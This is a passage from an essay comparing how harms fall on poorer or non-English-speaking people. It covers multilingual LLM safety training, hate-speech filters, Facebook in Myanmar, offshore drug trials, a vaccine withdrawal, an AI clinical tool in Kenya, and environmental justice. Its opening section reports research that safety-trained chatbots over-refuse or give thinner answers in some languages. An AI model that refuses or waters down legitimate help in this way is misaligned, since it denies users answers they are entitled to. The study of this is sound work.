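| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −13.6 |
| Thai | −1.2 | +12.5 | +21.1 | −12.4 |
| Average difference | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues found that people who use other languages bear a higher "Safety Cost" than English speakers with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3.3 shows almost no difference on average, and with Qwen3, English speakers had the highest Safety Cost. The researchers nevertheless write that users of other languages "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost".

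The word "cost" can also mislead, because a figure below 50 per cent means that the version with safety training won more often. Even in Thai, the altered copy of Gemma 3 won only 38.6 per cent of the contests. Removing the refusals slightly damaged that copy's general ability, which may be part of the reason. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the individual figures.

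For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, the differences do seem to come mainly from safety training. On questions with nothing alarming in them, Gemma 3's average gap fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points and Qwen2.5's disappeared. On the questions closest to the line between harmless and harmful, much of the loss came from outright refusals. On the others, the safety-trained models usually answered but gave less practical detail or covered less of the topic, so a developer who counted only refusals would miss this loss.

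Many languages got both weaker protection and a larger loss of usefulness than English. The researchers measured protection by how far safety training reduced unsafe answers to harmful prompts. By their figures, nine of the 20 pairings of model and language did worse than English on both counts, and each of the five languages did so with at least one model. The clearest case is Llama 3.3 in Arabic, which gave unsafe answers to 15.2 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 7.9 per cent in English, and whose loss of usefulness was 4.6 points larger. Some of the other cases are marginal. For example, Gemma 3 gave 18 unsafe answers in Korean and 17 in English, out of 315 each.

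Yoon and colleagues argue that Qwen3's safeguards do less damage outside English because they engage less there. In a training experiment that supports this, they gave one copy of a smaller Qwen3 model 20,000 safety examples in English and another copy 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages. The damage from safety training was 57.9 per cent in English and averaged 41.6 per cent in four other languages. English safety examples seem to have their strongest effects, both good and bad, in English.

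The method works only on models whose weights are public, and these four date from 2024 and 2025. Another AI model translated the questions, although Korean and Chinese speakers rated a sample of the translations highly. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked the AI judge's verdicts and agreed with about 77 per cent of them. No native speaker checked the verdicts in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai, but a second AI judge found nearly the same gaps in Chinese, Korean and Thai.

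A developer that learned its model was unsafe in Vietnamese might make it refuse more often. With a model like Gemma 3, Vietnamese speakers would then lose even more of the helpful answers that English speakers receive.

### Filters that read the words

Many companies also use filters to check what people write or what a model answers. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open filters in eleven languages on hateful statements that contained no slurs or insults, and on harmless statements that resembled hate, for instance because the writer quoted abuse to condemn it. The table shows results for three of the filters, giving the share of harmless statements flagged and then the share of hateful ones missed.

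| Filter | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The keyword list recognises almost no Arabic, so it catches none of the hateful Arabic statements. Judged only on false alarms, it would still seem to treat Arabic speakers very well. PolyGuard flags a larger share of harmless statements in Arabic than in English, and also misses a larger share of hateful ones.

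The larger version of Qwen3Guard distinguished hate from harmless speech much better than the smaller version in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it. Speakers of English dialects can fare badly too. In earlier research that Sabadin and colleagues cite, classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English.

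The false-alarm rates would be far lower in ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose harmless statements that are easy to mistake for hate. The two AI models in the table were also built to check chatbot requests, not to police hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds its own safety systems, though they did not test its products.

### Moderators, complaints and Myanmar

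Human moderators can correct a filter's mistakes only in languages they can read. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In its first such report, in late 2023, the social network X listed 2,294 for English, 81 for German, 52 for French, and one each for Dutch and Polish. It listed none for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. Its next report listed about a fifth fewer moderators, covering seven EU languages instead of 11.

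These numbers do not show how many posts each moderator had to check, and moderators can use translation software. But one Polish speaker cannot check posts day and night for a country of nearly 40 million people. The law does not require platforms to report how many of their moderators read Hausa or Burmese.

Facebook's record in Myanmar shows how serious the consequences of weak moderation outside English can be. For years, soldiers and nationalists there spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, on Facebook. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts, although millions of people in Myanmar used the site. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

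Facebook also removed harmless posts in Burmese. In 2017 it began removing posts that contained a slur often aimed at Muslims, but the same word forms part of many ordinary expressions, and the company admitted that it had trouble telling the uses apart. Moderators who knew Burmese well could have caught both these wrongful removals and the harmful posts that Facebook left up.

Complaints did not make up for the staff shortage. In September 2017, messages warning of imminent attacks spread among Buddhists and Muslims in Myanmar. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said the company's systems had detected them. Civil society groups in Myanmar replied in an open letter that they had found the messages themselves and reported them by email, and that the company had taken days to respond. Most people who saw such a message would not have known whom to email.

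A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a human rights review that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Neither established how many deaths Facebook's failures had caused. The UN mission called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in the country.

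By the end of 2018 Facebook had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers. They were a small expense for a company of its size, and it could have hired many of them years earlier. Withdrawing from Myanmar would have been a poor alternative, because most users there relied on Facebook as their main way of using the internet. When the army seized power in 2021, it blocked the site within days to stop people from organising against the coup.

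## Clinical trials moved to poorer countries

Facebook went to Myanmar to win users, whereas drug companies sometimes go to poorer countries to find test subjects for medicines they will sell mainly elsewhere. Doctors, governments and philosophers have argued about such trials since the 1990s and have written rules for them. AI developers do not yet have comparable rules.

The sponsor of a trial, the company or agency that organises and usually pays for it, has several reasons to run it abroad. Patients are easier to recruit where few already take other medicines or take part in other trials. McGuireWoods, an American law firm, told its clients in 2009 that trials can often be easier to complete in other countries. Trials abroad also cost less. In the same year, American researchers reported that a leading Indian hospital charged less than a tenth as much per patient as a second-tier American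 one. Some diseases are so rare in rich countries that nobody could test a treatment there.

The American health department's inspector general found that 80 per cent of the drug applications approved in 2008 relied partly on foreign trials. The FDA had inspected fewer than 1 per cent of the foreign sites, though many of these sites were in western Europe, where local regulators are strong.

When a drug company runs a trial in its home country, participants take a risk with an untested drug, and they and their neighbours can usually get it later if it works. When the company moves the trial to a country where few people can afford the drug, participants still take the risk, but most of the later benefit goes to patients and shareholders elsewhere. Participants may benefit during the trial, which often provides better care than they would otherwise receive.

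### Trovan in Kano

In 1996 bacterial meningitis infected more than 100,000 people in Nigeria and killed at least 12,000, according to the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was developing an antibiotic called Trovan, with expected American sales of up to a billion dollars a year. Its researchers enrolled about 200 sick children at a hospital in the northern city of Kano. About half received Trovan and the rest received ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group.

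There was a case for the research, because a drug that children could swallow would be very useful in an epidemic with too few nurses to give injections. According to Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009), a request to the US Supreme Court, the company had already tested Trovan in thousands of adults. But a panel of Nigerian medical experts later concluded that the trial was illegal. Its report stayed secret for five years, until The Washington Post obtained a copy. Deseret News' *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, a reprint of the Post's article, describes the findings:

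- Pfizer never obtained the Nigerian government's authorisation.
- No records showed that anyone had told the children or their parents about the experiment.
- The Kano doctor named as principal investigator had little real part in running the trial. He admitted writing a letter of ethical approval afterwards and backdating it.
- One ten-year-old girl received Trovan for three days while her condition worsened, and died without being given another antibiotic.

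Pfizer replied that the government had known about the trial and that parents had agreed verbally after local nurses explained it to them. It expressed regret for the false letter but said it had believed at the time that its staff had followed proper procedure.

Pfizer also maintains that Trovan saved lives. About 5 per cent of the children who took it died, compared with about 12 per cent of everyone infected in the epidemic. But Doctors Without Borders' *Pfizer Falsely Claims MSF Involvement in the Company's Unethical 1996 Drug Trials* notes that the charity was treating children in the same hospital with an approved antibiotic. A child who stayed out of the trial could have had that treatment, so the comparison with the whole epidemic makes Trovan look better than it should. The comparison with ceftriaxone is also weak. A difference of one death between groups of about 100 could easily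 be chance, and the BMJ reported that Pfizer acknowledged in 2007 that some children had received only a third of the recommended ceftriaxone dose. The company said the full injections were too painful.

Nigerian children gained nothing from Trovan afterwards. The FDA approved it for adults in 1997 but never for American children. The agency severely restricted the drug in 1999 after reports of liver damage and deaths, and European regulators banned it.

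Families sued Pfizer in New York in 2001. Pfizer argued that a private company could not be liable under international law unless a government had known of, or taken part in, the specific wrong. In January 2009 a divided appeals court let the case go ahead, according to a summary by the children's rights group CRIN. That July Pfizer settled separately with Kano State, denying any wrongdoing. It agreed to pay up to 35 million dollars to participants, 30 million for local health projects and 10 million for the state's legal costs. Pfizer settled the American cases in 2011.

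If all 200 children had claimed equal shares of the fund, each would have received 175,000 dollars, a large sum in Kano. Pfizer's whole settlement, reached 13 years after the trial, was less than a tenth of one year's expected American sales of the drug. A company that foresaw this settlement in 1996 would have had little financial reason to be more careful.

The trial also harmed people who had no connection with it. According to Courthouse News, the appeals court cited a report that distrust of Pfizer's experiment had contributed to an 11-month boycott of polio vaccination in Kano. Polio then spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had eliminated it.

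### The zidovudine trials

Much of the argument about Trovan concerns what Pfizer told parents. A more difficult dispute began in 1997 over trials that had a clear public purpose and the approval of host governments.

Three years earlier, American and French researchers had shown that zidovudine, also called AZT, cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25 per cent to 8 per cent. Women took pills for much of their pregnancy and received the drug through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The drug cost about 800 dollars per mother, while some African governments spent around ten dollars a person on health each year. Researchers therefore wanted to test a much shorter and cheaper course.

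Most of the new trials compared the short course with a placebo. Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard on HIV* (1997) criticised 15 studies in countries including Ivory Coast, Uganda, Thailand and the Dominican Republic. At least nine received money from the American government, five received money from other foreign governments, and the United Nations AIDS programme funded one, according to *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998).

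Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, doctors at the American consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the researchers were letting babies catch a fatal infection that the researchers knew how to prevent. Both government-funded studies in the United States gave every woman an effective drug. Only one of the 16 studies in poorer countries did, as Public Citizen told the American health secretary. *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries* (Angell, 1997), an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, took the same side. On this view, a researcher who enrols a woman becomes responsible for her care, and is no less responsible if her government is poor.

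Critics did not want to stop the research. According to The University Record's *Placebo-controlled trials on human subjects in developing countries draw criticism*, Lurie said the researchers should ask whether a shorter course would keep most of the benefit of the long one. They could find out by giving one group the shorter course and another the long one, with no placebo.

Varmus and Satcher headed the two American agencies funding the studies, the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). Women at these sites normally received no drug against transmission, so Varmus and Satcher argued that those given a placebo would be no worse off than if they had not enrolled. They also argued that placebo trials gave definite answers about whether a treatment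 was safe and effective in the place where doctors would use it.

If 8 per cent of babies caught HIV with the long course and 15 per cent with the short one, a government that could afford only the short course would still not know whether to buy it. Without treatment, the rate varied from about 15 to 40 per cent between places, partly because of breastfeeding. The short course would be useless where the untreated rate was 15 per cent, but would halve infections where it was 30 per cent. A placebo group would settle the question by measuring the local rate. Records of untreated mothers from earlier years could help, but those women might have differed in other ways.

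Some of the strongest defenders of the trials worked in the host countries. Edward Mbidde, who chaired the AIDS research committee at the Uganda Cancer Institute, wrote to the National Institutes of Health that Ugandans were conducting these studies on their own people and for their people's good. Danstan Bagenda and Philippa Musoke-Mudido, researchers at Makerere University in Kampala, argued in The Washington Post that people who lived among African patients could speak for them more credibly than distant critics.

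The local scientists' view deserves considerable weight, because they knew what Ugandan clinics could provide and would have to live with the results. But they were not the women taking the pills, and researchers gain funding and standing from a trial. In Abidjan, a New York Times reporter met a participant who was still unsure how the trial worked, and a local scientist's support does not make up for that confusion.

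The first result came from Thailand in February 1998. The short course had cut transmission by about half, from 18.9 to 9.4 per cent. There were 37 infected babies in the placebo group and 18 in the treated group, so giving everyone the drug might have prevented about 19 infections. In a country where 20,000 women with HIV gave birth each year, the short course would prevent about 1,900 infections a year, or more than five a day. If a placebo trial brought in treatment four days sooner, it would therefore prevent as many infections as it had allowed by withholding the drug from the placebo group.

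This calculation strongly favours the defenders if the placebo saved time and the government then paid for the drug. Thailand soon offered it nationally. Elsewhere progress was much slower, and in 2004 only about one in ten pregnant women with HIV in poorer countries received any drug to protect their babies. The critics' design also proved workable. Another trial in Thailand gave all 1,437 women zidovudine, for different lengths of time, and by 2000 it had shown that the shortest course was clearly worse than the longest. But the mothers there used infant formula, so the result was less useful in African countries where most women breastfed.

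Sponsors stopped using placebos after the first Thai result, but the dispute continued. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Detailing Unethical Nevirapine (Viramune) Trials*, objected that a Ugandan trial had kept enrolling women for 14 months without offering them drugs before labour. The trial compared zidovudine, started in labour, with nevirapine, given as one dose to the mother and one to the baby. Nevirapine cut transmission by almost half and cost about four dollars. Lurie and Wolfe acknowledged that the finding offered hope but still thought the researchers had wronged the women who took part.

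### The rules and their disputes

The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, has repeatedly revised its ethical principles for research, partly in response to these arguments. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) describes the latest revision, which took 30 months and included meetings in São Paulo on placebos, at the Vatican on research in poor settings, and in Johannesburg on access to treatment after trials. The drafting group replaced "subjects" with "participants" out of respect, according to the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024). Most AI companies do nothing comparable when they set their risk tolerance.

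The Declaration generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. When a proven treatment exists, they may use a placebo only if there are compelling scientific reasons and participants face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from not receiving the proven treatment. Since HIV infection is serious and irreversible, the zidovudine trials would probably fail this test.

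The other main guidelines come from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which wrote its 2016 version with the World Health Organization. CIOMS normally allows a placebo in place of an effective treatment only if the added risk is minor, but it acknowledges in its commentary that people still disagree about trials of cheaper treatments for countries that cannot provide the best one. In 2008 the FDA stopped requiring foreign trials to follow the Declaration of Helsinki and instead adopted rules on good clinical practice, which require consent and ethical review but restrict placebos less.

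A related dispute is over what the host community should receive. Older CIOMS guidelines asked sponsors to make a successful product reasonably available there after the trial. In 2001, researchers and ethicists from Africa and Western countries met in Malawi and objected that this counts only one kind of benefit and offers nothing if the product fails. They proposed asking instead whether the community receives fair benefits. These could include clinics, training, jobs or a share of the profits, and the community would judge whether the offer was good enough. An earlier trial of a hepatitis A vaccine in about 40,000 Thai children shows the difference. The sponsors had made no firm promise to supply the vaccine to Thailand afterwards, but the children were protected against hepatitis and the area got better health services.

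The fair benefits approach gives communities more freedom, but several communities may be competing for the same trial. The philosophers Alex London and Kevin Zollman argue that a sponsor can then in effect hold an auction, in which communities compete by accepting less. A fixed rule that treatments must be made available after the trial prevents some of this bidding. The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki keeps a version of this rule. Sponsors must arrange in advance for participants to keep receiving a treatment that helped them, unless an ethics committee approves an exception. CIOMS goes further and asks sponsors to make every effort to supply the wider community.

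Both documents require ethics committees in the sponsor's country and the host country to approve international research. The host committee can refuse a trial, a power that few people exposed to AI risks have. But this requires a working committee, and the Kano hospital had none in March 1996. A committee may also find it hard to refuse if its hospital needs income from trials.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* requires researchers to ensure "appropriate compensation and treatment" for participants harmed by a study. CIOMS adds that participants must not have to give up their right to claim compensation. Such duties can also drive research away. In 2013 India made sponsors pay for a broad range of injuries, including some that resulted from a drug not working. The US National Institutes of Health put about 40 trials there on hold, and India later narrowed the rules.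 The 2024 Declaration accounts for this danger by requiring researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable groups against the harms of including them.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Suppose that moving a trial abroad saves a sponsor 20 million dollars and leaves each of 1,000 participants the equivalent of 500 dollars better off, counting both the medical care they receive and the risk they take. Everyone understands the terms and agrees. The participants gain half a million dollars in total, while the sponsor keeps almost 98 per cent of the combined gain.

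The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that such a deal can be exploitative, even though both sides consent and benefit, if the weaker side accepts an unfair share of the gain because its alternatives are so poor. In 2001, for example, an American company, Discovery Laboratories, planned to test Surfaxin, a drug for premature babies with failing lungs, in Latin American hospitals that could not afford similar drugs already on the market. Half of the 650 babies would have received a placebo. All of them would have had better equipment than usual, so nearly any parent would have agreed. After protests, the company compared Surfaxin with existing drugs instead.

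A strong objection to calling such deals wrong is that the sponsor could have kept the trial at home without wronging anyone abroad, and the participants would then have received nothing. It seems odd to blame a company for a deal that makes them better off. Wertheimer took this problem seriously and doubted that unfairness alone was enough reason to ban a deal that both sides wanted.

The reply works better against a ban than against a demand for better terms. If a rule required the sponsor in the example to spend another 5 million dollars on the participants, the sponsor would still save 15 million by going abroad, and each participant would get 5,000 dollars more. If the rule required another 25 million, the sponsor would stay at home and the participants would lose even the original 500 dollars. The regulator therefore needs a rough estimate of the sponsor's gain, which the sponsor has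 reason to understate. It also has to watch other countries, because a neighbour with weaker rules could attract the trial.

A sponsor also has less freedom once a trial begins. Even if it had no duty to send doctors to Kano, a doctor treating a child there has a duty to switch drugs if the first one isn't working.

### A vaccine withdrawn in America

Too much caution can kill far more people than a bad trial. In August 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By the following July, doctors had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage that can be fatal without prompt treatment. The CDC advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it in October.

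Later research put the risk of intussusception at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. Rotavirus killed perhaps 40 American children a year, or about one in every 100,000 born. Worldwide it killed around 440,000 a year, nearly all in poorer countries, and in the worst affected countries about one child in 250 died of it. The table compares America with a poor country. It assumes that the vaccine would prevent 80 per cent of rotavirus deaths in America but only 50 per cent in the poor country, since such vaccines often work less well in poor countries. It also assumes that intussusception would kill 1 per cent of affected infants in America and half of them in the poor country.

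| Per 100,000 vaccinated infants | United States | High-mortality country |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 1 | 400 |
| Deaths prevented | 0.8 | 200 |
| Cases of intussusception caused | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths caused | 0.1 | 5 |

Even if every infant in the poor country who developed intussusception died, the vaccine would prevent 20 deaths for each one it caused. On these figures it would have saved lives in America too, though only about 28 a year among four million births. American officials had reasons not to accept the risk. They did not yet know how large it was, and the first data suggested it might be considerably higher than these figures assume. Most American parents could take a dehydrated baby to hospital. A vaccine that injured healthy infants might also have put parents off other vaccines.

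Those officials did not forbid other countries to use RotaShield. But Wyeth had lost its main market and had little commercial reason to keep making the vaccine, and officials in poorer countries were reluctant to give children a vaccine that Americans had rejected. Their reluctance is understandable after what happened in Kano, because a rumour that foreigners were sending a discarded vaccine could have damaged other vaccination programmes as well.

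The Canadian bioethicist Charles Weijer argued in the BMJ in 2000 that RotaShield's benefits might still outweigh its risks for children in poorer countries. Newer vaccines went on sale in 2006, after trials of more than 60,000 infants each, and in 2009 the World Health Organization recommended rotavirus vaccination in all countries. It is hard to say how many children died because of the delay, since price and supply would have limited RotaShield's use. If it had reached a tenth of the children at risk and prevented half the deaths among them, it would have saved about 22,000 lives a year.

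### Penda Health's clinical assistant

Penda Health, a company with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool on patients in conditions much like those of a medical trial. Most of its patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to an OpenAI model during each visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for advice, or a red alert. The clinician makes every decision but must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

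In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had it. OpenAI presented the partnership as a way to close the gap between what models can do and how people use them.

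Whether patients got better is less clear. About a week later, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool still felt unwell, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits and helped analyse the results.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, more independent trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients with funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Treatment failed, for example when a patient came back with the same symptoms, in 2.2 per cent of cases with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics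 and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the trial's result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers might not guess from that figure that the tool's group had slightly more failures before statistical adjustment. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

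Six Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians with the tool kept better notes and made better treatment plans. The same doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Six patients died during the trial, but reviewers linked none of the deaths to the tool.

Penda meets several of the conditions for medical research well. Kenya has too few doctors, and Penda's staff designed the tool around Kenyan treatment guidelines. The tool costs about four cents a patient, and in the trial spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Penda can keep using the tool, and can switch to a different model if OpenAI raises its prices. The people of Kano had no similar prospect of benefiting from Trovan.

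Consent was weaker in the first study. Kenyan authorities approved it, and an ethics committee decided that patients did not need to give specific consent because their care would be the same as in Penda's planned rollout. That reasoning would let almost any company avoid asking for consent by calling an experiment a rollout. Patients could refuse to let researchers use their records, and did so in 22 per cent of eligible visits, but Penda had switched the tool on by clinician, so refusing did not change whether a patient's clinician had it. In the second trial, researchers told patients about the AI and obtained written consent, and 322 people declined.

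The first study also raised a version of the placebo question. The software checked the notes of clinicians in the comparison group but hid its alerts from them. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after the software had produced several hidden red alerts. Showing them might have helped, but the software initially raised a red alert in nearly half of that group's visits, and nobody yet knew whether showing such alerts improved care. In the zidovudine trials, by contrast, researchers withheld a treatment already proven elsewhere.

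Oversight is likely to be weaker once the research ends. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Mateen hopes to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the trial, warned that even approved AI can cause harm and needs active oversight. Clinicians remained responsible for treatment in the trial, so a patient injured by bad advice would probably have to claim against Penda rather than OpenAI.

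### Users who never enrol

Most people who ask a chatbot for medical advice have far less protection than Penda's trial patients. Nobody asks them to join a study or explains what researchers hope to learn. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues telephoned patients after three days and again after two weeks, and lost touch with fewer than 1 per cent of those in the main comparison. If a man in Nairobi asks a chatbot about chest pain and dies that night, the developer sees only that he stopped writing. The trial also had an independent safety board, which reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

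A developer usually has no comparison group either, so even a large rise in deaths among people who were already ill could go unnoticed. The developer can also replace a model overnight. Agweyu and colleagues tested one version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and their results may not apply to its successors.

Some research rules would be too strict for ordinary AI use. Trial participants accept tests and uncertainty partly for the sake of future patients, which is why researchers owe them special protection. But chatbot users mostly want an answer for themselves. If every new model needed signed consent forms and approval from an ethics committee in each country, many people would wait months for help they could use now, and people in the countries with the fewest committees would probably wait longest.

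The rules for trials also depend on somebody knowing who the participants are. Pfizer could set up a fund for the Kano children because it had enrolled them, though the fund's trustees still had to verify who had taken part. A developer has no list of the people harmed by its model's advice, and is even less likely to have one of the people harmed by what someone else did with the model.

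## Pollution and waste sent to poorer communities

A factory has a fixed location, unlike a chatbot, so researchers can count who lives near it. Since the 1980s, environmental justice researchers have used such counts to study who lives with pollution and waste, and why. They measure how close people live to a hazard, how much of a pollutant those people breathe, or how much illness it causes. Distance is the easiest of these to measure but the least reliable guide to harm, because smoke from a tall chimney may do little harm to people nearby and more to a town downwind.

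Such figures measure how pollution and waste are distributed. The American political theorist David Schlosberg argued that communities also demand fair procedure and recognition. Procedure is fair if the people exposed get the relevant information and have a real part in the decision. Recognition means that officials treat those people's knowledge and way of life as important.

Kettleman City, California, already had a large toxic waste landfill when the landfill's operator proposed an incinerator there. About 40 per cent of residents spoke only Spanish, but the county published its long environmental review in English. In 1991 a judge ruled that the lack of a translation had kept residents from taking part meaningfully, and the company later dropped the plan. The incinerator might have been safe, but the county had given many residents no way to judge that.

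### Warren County and the first surveys

In 1978 a haulier secretly sprayed oil containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along about 240 miles of North Carolina roads. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, which was poor and mostly Black. Residents feared for their wells because the water table was close to the surface. When the trucks came in 1982, police arrested more than 500 protesters. The state filled the landfill anyway and had to decontaminate it two decades later.

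One of those arrested, the congressional delegate Walter Fauntroy, asked Congress's investigators to look for a pattern in where landfills were placed. Their 1983 report covered only the four large off-site hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states, so it could not establish a national pattern. Most people living near three of the landfills were Black, and at least 26 per cent of the people near each of the four were below the poverty line.

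A 1987 national study by the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, compared postal districts with and without commercial hazardous waste facilities. On average, minorities made up 12 per cent of residents in districts with no facility, 24 per cent in those with one, and 38 per cent in those with several or with one of the largest landfills. Race was a better predictor of where the facilities were than income or house prices.

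In 1994 a team at the University of Massachusetts, with funding from a waste company, repeated the comparison using census tracts, which are usually smaller. They found no significant difference in the share of Black residents between tracts with and without a facility. The industry funding was a reason to check the study, but the flaw was in its method. Many facilities stand near the edge of a tract, so people across the street were counted as living in a tract without one. Later researchers instead counted everyone within a set distance of a facility. They found that in 2000 people of colour made up 56 per cent of residents within three kilometres of a facility and 30 per cent elsewhere.

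### Which came first

Data from a single point in time cannot show whether companies chose minority neighbourhoods or minorities moved in later because homes near a waste site were cheap. The law professor Vicki Been raised this problem in the 1990s. If people mostly move in later, a fairer process for choosing sites will not keep the burden evenly spread for long. Some would add that the newcomers accepted the pollution in return for lower rent.

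Researchers have tested this by comparing each neighbourhood's population before and after the facility opened:

- Been and Francis Gupta (1997) studied 544 communities across the United States. Facilities that opened in the 1970s and 1980s did not go disproportionately to Black areas, but they did go disproportionately to Hispanic ones. There was little sign that minorities moved in afterwards.
- Manuel Pastor and colleagues (2001) found that in Los Angeles County, the choice of site explained more of the pattern than later moves did.
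- Paul Mohai and Robin Saha (2015) used the circle method for facilities that opened nationwide between 1966 and 1995. Companies had tended to choose neighbourhoods that were already poorer and less white, and often ones that white residents had begun to leave.

The evidence therefore suggests that unequal exposure to hazardous waste results mainly from decisions about where to put facilities, though it is less decisive for Black neighbourhoods than activists sometimes suggest. People also move in response to pollution. The economists Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh found that residents of urban California left neighbourhoods where large polluters opened and moved towards ones where polluters closed.

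Even where people moved in after the pollution began, cheap rent is weak evidence that they consented to the risk. Many American landlords and lenders long refused Black customers in cleaner districts, and a tenant may not know what is in the ground. Companies may also have picked these places for cheap land and nearby motorways, without considering race. That would affect how much blame they deserve, but it would not reduce the residents' exposure.

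### Who causes pollution and who breathes it

Most of these studies leave out the people who benefit. In 2019 the engineer Christopher Tessum and colleagues compared the fine-particle pollution that each American ethnic group caused through its spending with the pollution it breathed. They traced household purchases back through the economy to the farms, power stations and lorries behind them, then used an air quality model to estimate where those emissions went. Their measure of inequity was

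(exposure breathed − exposure caused) / exposure caused.

Non-Hispanic white Americans were exposed to 17 per cent less air pollution than the exposure their consumption caused. Black Americans were exposed to 56 per cent more, and Hispanic Americans to 63 per cent more. Differences in how much people consumed and how much pollution they breathed contributed about equally to the gap, while differences in what they bought mattered less.

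Between 2002 and 2015, exposure fell by about half for all three groups, but the relative gap between them stayed large. A regulator could fairly call the overall fall a success. The study assigns pollution to shoppers, but they rarely know which power station supplied the electricity used to make their goods and have no control over where it is, so the study is better evidence of who benefits than of who is to blame.

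Comparisons within one country also leave out pollution from making its imports abroad. An international team estimated in 2017 that consumption in the United States and western Europe was linked to about 108,600 early deaths a year in China from fine particles. The estimate does not count the jobs and income China gained from exporting the goods.

### The Summers memo

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, signed a memo on whether the bank should encourage more dirty industry to move to poorer countries. It called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". After the memo leaked, Brazil's environment secretary called the reasoning "perfectly logical but totally insane". Summers said he had meant to provoke debate, and Lant Pritchett, a junior colleague, later said he had drafted the memo. Whatever they intended, the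 argument is worth answering because each of its three reasons resembles ordinary economic practice.

The memo's first reason is that illness costs a country the earnings of those who fall sick or die, so pollution does the least damage where wages are lowest. Measuring harm by lost earnings is the memo's weakest premise, because it implies that the death of a pensioner who earns nothing costs the country nothing. Using the value of a statistical life avoids this result, but analysts who scale that value by income still value poorer people's lives less.

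The memo also assumes that the first units of pollution do little harm and later ones do more, so clean places should take some from dirty ones. This is true of some pollutants, such as those a river can break down in small amounts. But for fine particles, most evidence suggests that risk rises fastest at low concentrations, so an extra microgram may do more harm to a person in clean air than to one in a smoggy city. Moving a factory out of a crowded city can still save lives because it exposes fewer people, but a sparsely populated place in a rich country would serve just as well.

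The memo's remaining reason is that people care more about a clean environment as they grow richer. Its example is a pollutant that slightly raises the risk of prostate cancer, which matters less where many children die before the age of five. This is partly right, because a government with little money should probably spend it on vaccines before rare cancers. But buried waste can still be there after residents have escaped the poverty that made it seem acceptable. If incomes grow by 5 per cent a year, they quadruple in about 28 years, and by then the residents may want the waste removed and have to pay for it.

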